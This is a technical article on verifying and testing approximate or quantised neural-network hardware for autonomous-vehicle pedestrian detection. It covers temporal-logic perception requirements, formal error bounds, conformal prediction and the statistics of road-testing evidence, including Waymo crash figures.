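With its tighter batch limits, the strict version saves about 40% less than the relaxed version. It still allows a loss of 19 points on a single batch.

The printed formula for the cap has a reversed sign. It limits how much better the compressed network may be than the baseline, so a network that misclassified all 16 images in a batch would satisfy it. The description in words makes the intention clear, but a search program would follow the formula. Engineers should test a formula on a few examples with known answers before relying on it.

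Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos also note that the cap makes no sense for batches of one image, which are common on small devices, because each batch then has either no error or one. A car that processes one frame at a time has the same problem, so a useful limit has to count errors across frames.

### What the guarantee covers

Spantidi and colleagues' guarantee covers only the images used in the search, which are 25% of each dataset, or 25 batches for CIFAR-100. Even if none of 25 randomly chosen batches exceeds the cap, up to 11% of all batches could exceed it (at 95% confidence). The real risk may be higher, because the search selects settings that suit these batches and is designed to leave little margin.

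The images are also unlike driving scenes. In the CIFAR and GTSRB tests, they are 32 pixels square and the network only classifies them, so the tests do not measure how often it misses pedestrians or misplaces bounding boxes. The limits also cover only the accuracy lost through approximation, so a network can meet them and still make every error that its exact baseline makes.

The formulas use temporal logic, but none of them depends on the order of the images within a batch or the order of the batches. Suppose a batch consisted of 100 consecutive video frames, and a frame counted as correct if the network found the pedestrian ahead. The cap would allow 15 additional misses, and the robustness would be the same whether they were scattered or consecutive, although a tracker could compensate only for the scattered ones.

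### Formulas that follow road users

An engineer could use STL to limit the number of consecutive frames in which the network misses a particular pedestrian. But the number of road users changes from frame to frame, and *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers can define STL signals for a fixed number of objects but not for arbitrarily many.

Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 to solve this problem. It adds a way to say "for every object in the frame". Each object has an ID number, a class, a confidence score and a bounding box. A formula can compare an object's values in one frame with its values in later frames.

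In the patent application *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fainekos, Ben Amor and colleagues (2020) give a rule for cyclists. If the network reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must keep reporting that object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames. They tested SqueezeDet, a small detector, against this rule on a KITTI recording. The detector violated the rule because it reported a pedestrian in the cyclist's place in frames 84 and 85.

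The robustness of such a rule works as it does in STL. If the lowest confidence in the next five frames is 0.65, the margin is 0.05. A wrong class gives a robustness of minus infinity, because no distance is defined between "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

Fainekos and colleagues also propose a relaxed rule for software that can predict an object's motion despite a change of class. It accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. According to Arizona State University's granted patent, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, the recording satisfies this rule. The Uber car in Tempe erased an object's movement history whenever the object's class changed, so a team that used the relaxed rule could have overlooked the problem.

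In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) extended TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also describe how objects overlap or hide one another. One STPL rule requires that if a confidently detected object suddenly disappears when it is not near the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. They used this rule to check how people had labelled hidden objects in KITTI and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 recordings. Their program found three inconsistent frames in a 390-frame recording in less than two seconds. Checking arbitrary STPL formulas can take impractically long, but they identified a restricted group that a computer can check efficiently.

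Rules of this kind can work without labels, an advantage that Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues emphasise in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*. But without labels they can't reveal an object that the network has never reported, so a detector that reports nothing satisfies the cyclist rule.

Many of the rules also depend on the tracker giving each object the same identity number in every frame. In a six-frame example from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the numbers switch between people, which keeps one rule from applying where it should. An approximation that causes more missed detections could make these switches more frequent.

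Such rules need no labels, so they can also be checked in the car. PerceMon checks each new frame while a simulated car is driving. One rule requires any object detected with a confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, to have appeared in the previous frame too. This check took 0.54 milliseconds per frame with ten objects, well under the 100 milliseconds between frames. However, that was 39 times as long as with five objects, so the check could become too slow on crowded streets. The rule would also cause a false alarm if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van and the network detected the person immediately.

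### A limit on lost pedestrians

A requirement for approximate hardware could be that the network never misses a pedestrian within braking distance for more than k frames in a row. To test it, engineers need video in which people have labelled every pedestrian. Let near(p) mean that the real pedestrian p is visible and no farther away than a distance b, and detected(p) that the network reports p in the current frame. The requirement is then

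□ ∀p ( near(p) → ◇[0,k] ( detected(p) or not near(p) ) )

The symbol ∀p means "for every pedestrian p", and the arrow means "if … then". In words, whenever a pedestrian is near, the network must detect them in the current frame or one of the next k, unless they leave the area or disappear from view first. Because p stands for a real pedestrian, the network also violates the requirement if it never reports the person at all.

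A yes-or-no detection gives a search program little guidance, so it is better to define robustness as k minus the longest run of misses. Suppose k is 4 and a pedestrian is near for 20 frames. The exact baseline misses the pedestrian in frames 3, 4, 5 and 7, so its longest run is three frames and its robustness is 1. If an approximation adds a miss in frame 6, the run grows to five frames and the robustness falls to −1. If it adds a miss in frame 15 instead, the robustness stays at 1. Recall falls from 80% to 75% in both cases.

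The values of k and b must be based on the vehicle. k should not exceed the number of missed frames the tracker can bridge without dropping a pedestrian. The distance b must be longer than the braking distance, because the car keeps moving before it starts to brake. At 50 km/h and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 12 metres to brake, but it travels another 12.5 metres during nine missed frames and further still during the system's normal delay.

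A second requirement has to limit false detections, because a network that reported pedestrians everywhere would satisfy the first one. For example, engineers could limit the number of consecutive frames in which the network reports a nonexistent object in the car's path.

It is unclear whether anyone has used a requirement of this kind to configure approximate hardware. Both papers on batch limits cite the 2018 work on TQTL, but neither sets a limit for individual objects. *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions*, by Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues, uses TQTL to compare pedestrian detectors in fog and low light through differential testing, which runs two models on the same input and looks for differences. An engineer could compare an approximate network with its exact baseline in the same way.

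The search program would need few changes, since it only requires a robustness value and an energy estimate for each setting. The main obstacle is probably computing time. At ten frames a second, 100 runs on an hour of video would mean simulating the approximate multipliers in software for 3.6 million frames. Spantidi and colleagues report that an older method took more than a day for a simple evaluation of one ImageNet classifier. Engineers could save time by searching on short clips in which the exact baseline comes close to the limit, then checking the chosen setting on all the video.

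## What can be proved about an approximated network?

Engineers can prove limits on the error of one approximate multiplier and on how far a small quantised network differs from its exact baseline near a given input. For a full-size detector, the guarantees available so far are averages over many frames, which do not rule out a long run of misses.

### The largest error of a multiplier

*Formal Methods for Exact Analysis of Approximate Circuits* (Vasicek, 2019) describes how a logic solver finds a multiplier's worst-case error. Engineers first model a test circuit, called a miter. It sends the same two numbers to the exact and the approximate multiplier and outputs 1 if the products differ by more than a threshold T. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then searches for a pair of inputs that makes the output 1. If it finds one, the error can exceed T. If it proves that no such pair exists, the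 error never exceeds T.

Suppose a 2-bit multiplier returns 7 for 3 × 3 and the correct product for every other pair. With T = 1, the solver finds the pair (3, 3). With T = 2, it finds nothing, so the worst-case error is exactly 2. For larger circuits, engineers halve the range of possible thresholds with each run. About 16 runs are enough for an 8-bit multiplier, whose products have 16 bits.

Random testing gives no such limit, and its estimates can be far off. Vasicek cites error estimates for one kind of 32-bit adder that were wrong by more than a third with 10,000 random inputs and by more than 11% with 100,000.

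### From one product to a sum of 576

Suppose a solver has proved that an 8-bit multiplier is never wrong by more than 983, which is 1.5% of the 16-bit range. A neuron in the image classifier ResNet-34 may add up 576 products. The proven limit on the sum's error is then 576 × 983 = 566,208, but the error reaches that limit only if every product is wrong by the maximum in the same direction.

When errors partly cancel, their total is much smaller than the proven limit. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −983 and +983, each has a standard deviation of about 568. The sum of 576 such errors has a standard deviation √576 = 24 times as large, or about 13,600. The proven limit is 42 times this standard deviation.

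Alahakoon, Saadat and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, combine bias and spread in one formula. For m uncorrelated errors with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the sum is

mσ² + m²μ²

Bias grows faster than spread as m increases, as in the analysis by Zervakis and colleagues. In the example, the two terms are equal when μ is 568 / 24 ≈ 24, which is 2.4% of the proven limit. Two multipliers with the same worst-case error can therefore produce very different sums.

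Alahakoon and colleagues conclude that bias dominates in real networks, but their hardware test doesn't support this. They ran a classifier on a programmable chip with 12 settings of an adjustable multiplier, and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.5% as the standard deviation of the error fell from 0.0262 to 0.0161. The mean error was so small throughout that, in a sum of 576 products, it would have had to be about 50 times larger to matter as much as the spread. Accuracy was also higher at the settings with a clear positive bias than at the setting with almost none. The test therefore shows the effect of spread, and the argument that bias dominates relies on the formula and on simulations with artificial errors.

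The error then passes to the next layer. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and never makes an error larger, but the next layer's weights can. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 5, an error can grow fivefold per layer in the worst case, or 15,625-fold over six layers, and every layer adds new errors. An error limit that assumes the worst case at each layer soon exceeds the range of the network's output.

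### One circuit limit, accuracies from 28% to 86%

Ahmadi-Pour, Jha and colleagues at the University of Bremen tested how much a limit on worst-case error reveals about accuracy in *NPN-ApproxLib* (2026). They took 8-bit multipliers from two public libraries, choosing ones with a worst-case error below 1.5% of the 16-bit range. One of the libraries, FV-LIDAC, contains only formally verified circuits. They put each multiplier into the first convolution layer of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, and left all other layers exact.

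On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 28.1% to 86.4% with the FV-LIDAC multipliers and from 23.4% to 86.3% with those from the other library, EvoApproxLib. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

The multipliers' worst-case errors are at most 1.5%, but some are well below that, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Still, these are large losses from a single layer, and each sum in the first layer of MobileNetV2 adds only 27 products (3 by 3 pixels in three colours).

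A worst-case error limit does not determine how often errors occur, which inputs cause them or whether they cancel. For example, one multiplier might return 900 too much only when both inputs are above 250, and another whenever either input is below 10. Both have a worst-case error of 900. Because small values are common in neural networks, the first multiplier would almost always be right, while the second would often be wrong, returning 1,000 instead of 100 for 5 × 20. Even frequent errors affect accuracy only if they change which class gets the highest score.

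Ahmadi-Pour and colleagues therefore propose running the network with every candidate circuit. To make this feasible, they restrict the multiplier's building blocks, which leaves 600 designs, compared with 393,216 in FV-LIDAC's search. Designs that saved a little area or power lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy by only a few percent. An engineer who chooses a multiplier this way has a proven limit for the circuit and a test-set score for the network.

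### Comparing a quantised network with its baseline

A proof can cover a whole quantised network if the network is small. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) proves limits on the difference between the outputs of a quantised network and its exact baseline, for all inputs in a small neighbourhood of a given input.

The simplest method would be to work out the range of each network's output and subtract one range from the other. This is too pessimistic, because it allows for one network being at its highest value while the other is at its lowest, even though both receive the same input. QEBVerif instead follows the difference from layer to layer. For each connection, the new difference has two parts:

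quantised weight × difference in the input + difference in the weight × exact input

The program adds these up for each neuron, using the lowest and highest possible value of each part, and allows for rounding of the result.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Quantising it to 4 bits changes one weight from 1.2 to 1.25, for example. Subtracting the two networks' output ranges gives an upper bound of about 0.35 on the difference between their outputs. Tracking the difference through the layers lowers the bound to 0.24. The neighbourhood contains only 49 possible quantised inputs, and checking each one gives a true maximum of 0.15.

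If the limit is still too loose, the program writes both networks as a set of equations and inequalities (a mixed-integer linear program) and passes them to a solver, which can answer the question exactly, given enough time.

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence is at least 0.5, and a proof shows that quantisation changes this confidence by at most 0.1 for all images in the neighbourhood. The quantised detector will then report a pedestrian in each of those images where the exact baseline's confidence is at least 0.6.

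### How large can the network be?

The largest network in the QEBVerif tests has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and about 4 million parameters. It recognises handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 3 of 256 brightness levels and tried to prove five limits for each of 30 images. At 8 bits, the fast first stage proved 27 of the 150 limits and took more than four minutes per attempt. For a network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, it proved 136 of 150 and took just over a second per attempt. Some of the unproved limits may be false.

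A newer method gives tighter limits, but only for small neighbourhoods. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses zonotopes. These are shapes with slanted sides that record when two values depend on the same input and so cannot both be at their extremes. The method was tested on ten networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table shows the average width of the proven error range, so smaller is better.

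| Allowed change in each input (of 256 steps) | Zonotopes with added constraints | QEBVerif's symbolic method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 26 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

With either method, the range becomes very wide as the neighbourhood grows. At a change of 19 steps, the zonotope limits for 6-bit and 10-bit networks differ by less than 0.3%, although rounding is 16 times finer with 10 bits. The limit must come almost entirely from the looseness of the method rather than quantisation.

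*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement by certifying that a compressed network stays close to the original for at least a given share of the inputs in a neighbourhood, such as 99.99%. The largest network tested has five layers of 2,048 neurons, roughly 20 million weights, and classifies CIFAR-10 images. In this test the network was pruned but not quantised, and only 30 pixels of each image could change. Accepting 99.99% instead of 100% enlarged the certified neighbourhood by 9% to 20%. The share refers to random changes of pixel values, not to the changes that rain or glare would cause.

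This network has more weights than YOLOv8-S, which has 11.2 million parameters and is the smaller of the two driving detectors that Karjol and Hanna quantised. But a convolutional detector reuses each weight at thousands of image positions, so it computes far more values. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, the first layer of YOLOv8-S alone produces 3.3 million values, whereas the fully connected network has about 10,000 neurons. QEBVerif also does not support YOLOv8's activation function, which is smoother than ReLU.

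Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data* (2026), the leading verification program must fit its matrices on a single graphics processor. The weights alone take about 4 gigabytes for a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons.

Even a proof for a full-size detector would cover very little driving, because a proof for one frame would rarely cover the next. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between frames. This shifts the edges of nearby objects by several pixels and changes many pixels by far more than 3 brightness levels.

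The proof also has to match the chip's arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) warns that many verification programs wrongly assume unlimited precision, with potentially severe consequences. QEBVerif models rounding but assumes exact multiplication. For an approximate multiplier, engineers would have to add its proven error to every product, and the 566,208 from the earlier example would enter the calculation for each neuron.

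Sampling avoids these size limits. *ProCerDCL* (2026) treats the finished program as a black box, changes an input at random many times and derives a statistical upper bound on how often the answer becomes wrong. It also works for 8-bit networks. With one compiler, two generations of graphics processor gave identical results for all 200 test inputs. However, the method certifies only that one network's answers are stable under small random changes, not that they agree with those of its exact baseline.

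### Limits for random bit errors

Low voltage can also corrupt the memory that stores the weights. David Stutz and colleagues derived a statistical bound for this case and presented it in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) and *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021). They assume that each bit of each weight flips independently with probability p. A tester draws l random patterns of flipped bits, runs n test images with each pattern and measures the average error rate.

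The measured rate can be too low for two reasons, because the tester has seen only some of the possible patterns and only some of the possible images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, covers both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

ε = (1/√n + 1/√l) × √( ln((n + 1)/δ) / 2 )

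For 10,000 images, 100 patterns and δ = 1%, ε is 29 percentage points. With 10,000 patterns it falls to 5.3 points, and with a million patterns to 2.9. The formula does not depend on the network's size, so the bound would also hold for a driving detector. But a margin of several points is of little use if the motorway target allows only one severe miss in about seven billion frames.

The bound applies to the average over all error patterns, but a car with a few weak memory cells may have nearly the same pattern every day, and its error rate could be much higher than the average. The bound also assumes that bits flip independently, whereas timing errors in undervolted multipliers depend on the bit's position and on the previous calculation.

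### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also works for a network of any size. It uses labelled examples to choose a safety margin for the network's output. Because it needs only the outputs, engineers can apply it directly to an approximated network, provided they collect the examples on the same hardware.

Suppose engineers want to enlarge each pedestrian's box so that it covers the whole person at least 90% of the time. They take n = 99 labelled pedestrians that the network has detected and measure by how many pixels each box would have to grow. They sort these numbers and use the one at position

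⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.1, this is position 90. If the 90th smallest number is 12 pixels, they enlarge every future box by 12 pixels on each side.

If the next pedestrian comes from the same population as the other 99, the margin this pedestrian needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. For at least 90 of those places, 12 pixels will be enough, which proves the guarantee.

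This margin doesn't help a pedestrian without a box. Conformal risk control, an extension that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, can limit missed detections by adjusting the confidence threshold. Let the loss of a frame be the share of its pedestrians that the network misses. Lowering the threshold can only reduce this loss. The engineers choose the highest threshold for which

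(sum of the losses in n frames + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the next frame, in which the network might miss everyone. The table shows an invented example with 999 frames.

| Confidence threshold | Sum of losses | Value to compare with α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 | 8.4% |
| 0.3 | 57 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 46 | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 31 | 3.2% |

For α = 5%, the engineers would choose a threshold of 0.2. The expected share of missed pedestrians in the next frame is then at most 5%, but there are more false detections than with a higher threshold. If an approximation weakened the confidence scores, the engineers would have to choose a lower threshold and accept more false detections, but the 5% bound would still hold. If the network gives some pedestrians no box at any confidence, there may be no threshold that meets the bound.

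Under this formula, a strict limit requires a lot of labelled data. Even if the network missed nobody, 1/(n + 1) would have to be no larger than α, so for a limit of one miss in seven billion frames, the engineers would need about seven billion labelled frames.

### Why the promise does not hold for a stream

The 5% is an average over the whole population of frames, so it does not limit the miss rate at night. If a tenth of the frames show night scenes, a network that misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 32% at night still meets the guarantee, because its average is exactly 5%.

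The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that the calibration frames and the new frame could have come in any order with equal probability. Consecutive frames violate this because each one closely resembles the one before. A thousand frames from a 100-second recording may show only three or four pedestrians, so they contain far less information than a thousand frames from different drives.

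Calibrating on frames from many different drives makes the limit hold for a frame picked at random, but the misses in an hour of driving could still form a single three-minute gap.

Engineers could instead treat a whole encounter with a pedestrian as one example and use the longest run of missed frames as its score. With 999 recorded encounters and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that is four frames, there is at least a 99% probability that the next encounter will have no gap longer than four frames. This guarantee is much closer to what a tracker needs, and it requires only that the encounters are exchangeable, not the frames within them. But at 80 encounters an hour, the rate that Salay and colleagues assumed for stopped cars, a longer gap could occur almost once an hour.

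Adaptive conformal methods drop the assumption of exchangeable data. In the version that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the permitted failure rate changes after every frame:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the output failed in frame t and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. αₜ falls after a failure, which widens the margin, and rises slightly after a success. If αₜ drops below zero, the method has to return the widest possible box, which always covers the pedestrian but doesn't help the planner locate them.

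With α = 5%, γ = 0.01 and a starting value of 5%, the average failure rate over an hour is guaranteed to be within 0.3 percentage points of 5%, whatever happens on the road. But failures can still cluster. After 90 seconds without a failure, αₜ has risen from 0.05 to 0.5. Each failure lowers it by 0.0095, so the output can fail in 53 consecutive frames before αₜ falls below zero. At 50 km/h, the car travels more than 70 metres in that time.

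The method also requires feedback after each frame on whether the output was right. A car has no labels while it is driving. Later frames may show that it missed someone earlier, but that feedback comes late, and there is none for a pedestrian the car never detects.

### What each proof covers

| Proof | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error of a multiplier | The arithmetic, for every pair of inputs | How the errors affect detections |
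| Difference between a quantised network and its baseline | All inputs in the neighbourhood of a given input | Other inputs, and errors of the baseline itself |
| Bit-error bound | The average over images and random error patterns | A particular chip or a particular scene |
| Conformal prediction and risk control | The average over a population of exchangeable examples | Subgroups such as night scenes, and runs of errors |
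| Adaptive conformal methods | The average over a long stream | When the errors occur |

Engineers can't easily combine these proofs into a guarantee for a whole drive. The error bound for a multiplier is too loose to be useful in a proof about the network, and a proof about one frame no longer applies a tenth of a second later. Conformal methods avoid both problems because they don't analyse the network's internals, but guaranteeing a lower failure rate requires more labelled examples.

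## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes at most one severe accident per million hours, a manufacturer needs about three million hours of driving without a severe accident. If the manufacturer then changes the arithmetic in the perception network, it can reuse some of this evidence, but it can't simply count the old hours towards the new version.

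### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of trials that a system with failure rate p would pass only one time in 20:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since ln(0.05) is about −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For example, 300 emergency stops without a failure show with 95% confidence that the car fails in at most 1% of emergency stops.

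The table applies this to the targets that Oboril and colleagues derived from accident statistics, and to deaths per mile. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 cars that drives day and night.

| Claim | Limit | Driving without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents, lower target | 1 per million hours | 3 million hours | 3.4 years |
| Severe accidents, higher target | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 34 years |
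| Severe misses on the motorway | 1 per 200,000 hours | 600,000 hours | 8 months |
| Severe misses added by an approximation | 1 per 2 million hours | 6 million hours | 7 years |
| Deaths, no more than with human drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |

The last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report that used the US death rate for 2013 and assumed an average speed of 25 miles per hour. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher rate for 2022, 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which would lower the required test distance to 224 million miles.

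These distances are minimums because they assume that no failures occur. If there is one death, the required distance rises from 275 million to 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, and would cause about 96 deaths over that distance.

Testing for severe misses takes less driving than testing for accidents because most severe misses don't lead to a crash. But unlike a crash, a missed vehicle may leave no trace in the car's data, so someone would have to check all 600,000 hours of driving for misses.

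The required driving also depends on the confidence level. ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, uses the same formula in an example with 67% confidence (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). That reduces the required driving from 3/p to 1.1/p, but a system exactly at the limit would pass one test in three.

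A team also can't extend a failed test until it passes. Suppose it plans three million hours, has one accident, and extends the test to 4.74 million hours, which would have been enough if it had planned to allow one accident from the start. A car exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Testing alone and testing with prior evidence

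In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot confirm the failure rates expected of the most critical software. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing, or more than 300,000 years on one computer. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that if a system has run for t hours without a failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without one.

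Werling and colleagues call the same problem in cars the "approval trap". A manufacturer that builds a car and then tries to prove its safety only by driving it would need a large fleet and many years. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended the RAND conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence.

Manufacturers usually have other evidence, such as simulations and checks of the emergency braking software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines this evidence with road testing through conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which engineers can rarely justify. The conservative version needs only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that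 the car meets its design goal", and assumes the most pessimistic distribution consistent with it.

In this example, the design goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. In the most pessimistic case, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets this goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is safe enough are 9 to 1 before any road testing. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, so the test must multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.11.

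A test of 69 million miles without a death is enough. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of such a record, while a car with the human death rate has a 47% chance, so the record is about 2.11 times as likely for a car that meets the goal. The rule of three requires 275 million miles, about four times as many.

However, a car no safer than a human driver would pass this shorter test almost half the time, so most of the confidence comes from the prior belief. If engineers are only 10% confident at the start, they need 476 million miles, more than with the rule of three. By the same formulas, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, a far larger increase than in the classical calculation, because the most pessimistic assumption is now that a car meeting the goal would hardly ever cause a death.

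The method therefore helps most when the prior confidence has a solid basis. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that don't depend on machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. A good average score for a quantised detector would be a much weaker basis for 90% confidence.

### How many independent frames are in an hour?

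The rule of three assumes independent trials, but consecutive frames are not independent. Suppose a detector follows a lorry for an hour at ten frames a second and never misses it. Treating the 36,000 frames as separate trials would give an upper bound on the miss rate of 3 / 36,000, or about 0.008%. But all the frames show the same lorry, and the detector might miss the next one completely.

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would measure the miss rate as precisely as the n frames in the recording. If the correlation between misses is ρ for neighbouring frames, ρ² for frames two apart, and so on, it is

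n_eff = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

| Correlation between neighbouring frames | Effective sample size of one hour | Upper bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,000 | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 0.025% |
| 0.9 | 1,895 | 0.16% |
| 0.99 | 181 | 1.7% |

A correlation of 0.99 between consecutive frames is plausible, because it falls to 0.37 within ten seconds and a vehicle ahead often stays in view for longer than that. At that correlation, an hour of video would be worth about 180 independent frames, and the bound on the miss rate would be 200 times higher than the naive calculation gives.

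These bounds are rough because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no misses. Engineers also can't estimate the correlation between misses from a recording that contains none, so they would have to estimate it from other recordings or from how the confidence scores vary.

As with conformal prediction, counting whole encounters with road users is simpler than counting frames. At the 80 encounters an hour that Salay and colleagues assumed for stopped cars, one hour without a lost car gives a bound of 3/80, or about 4%. That bound is optimistic if all 80 encounters took place in similar conditions, such as on one sunny afternoon.

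### What Waymo's record shows

Through June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo compares the robotaxis' crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The expected numbers and Waymo's own numbers in the first two rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

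| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Chance can't explain a difference between 1,024 and 183 crashes, and the result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found an 80% reduction after the first 7.1 million miles. The human figure includes a correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, estimated at 32% of the total. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that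 found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The smallest reduction in the table is for rear-end crashes. Unnecessary braking after a false detection can cause such crashes, but the figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault and don't show how often Waymo's braking contributed.

A count of three serious crashes is small enough for chance to matter, but its 95% upper bound is only 7.75. If the human benchmark is right, Waymo has therefore cut serious crashes by at least 87%. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours, so the upper bound is one serious crash per 1.4 million hours. That rate would meet Oboril and colleagues' lower target of one per million hours, although they set the target for motorways and Waymo's figures cover city streets.

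Waymo's record can't yet show a reduction in deaths. At the national rates for 2013 and 2022, human drivers would have caused 3.0 to 3.6 deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just reach 95% confidence. The local rate on city streets may be different. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries.

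It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths when serious crashes have fallen by 95%. This could be wrong if an automated vehicle's rare errors were unusually deadly, for example if it hit a pedestrian at full speed because its detector missed them. Human drivers usually brake at least a little before such a collision.

The results also apply only where the cars have driven. The benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the US in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led Californian regulators to intervene. Millions of miles of good driving on city streets had not shown how the cars would handle construction zones on a freeway.

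### Miles driven with an earlier version

Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software and hardware. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison, and that recent versions account for most of the distance because the fleet has grown. The combined total is a sensible way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it doesn't show how safe the next version will be. Waymo evaluates each release separately before using it.

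*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that testing supports a reliability claim only if it was done with the same version of the software. Even a small change can make a car fail in situations it used to handle. But discarding all earlier miles after every update would make it impossible to gather enough evidence, since manufacturers update their software much more often than once every 12.5 years.

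Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the miles driven by one version of a vehicle reduce the testing needed for the next. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and engineers had the same 90% prior confidence as before that it met its design goal. If they are certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If they are 99% confident, B needs to drive 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80% confident, it needs to drive 170 million. The last figure is higher than A's 69 million because the engineers had prior confidence in A's design goal but have only the comparison with A to support B.

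The calculation needs a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, but approximate hardware usually makes a network slightly worse. Engineers could instead try to show that the approximation adds no more than a small, agreed number of failures, and subtract that number from the failure limit for the whole vehicle. Conservative Bayesian inference would need a different formula for that case.

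### What to retest when only the arithmetic changes

If the sensors, the trained weights and the planning software stay the same, much of the earlier evidence remains valid, because new multipliers don't change how often pedestrians step into the road, how well the brakes work or how much dirt collects on a camera lens.

Engineers have to retest everything that depends on the network's output, including how long detection gaps last, how often an object's class changes, and the confidence thresholds and safety margins they tuned on the old output. They also have to measure delay and temperature again, and test any other networks that run on the same chip, such as one that predicts where pedestrians will walk or one that serves as a backup.

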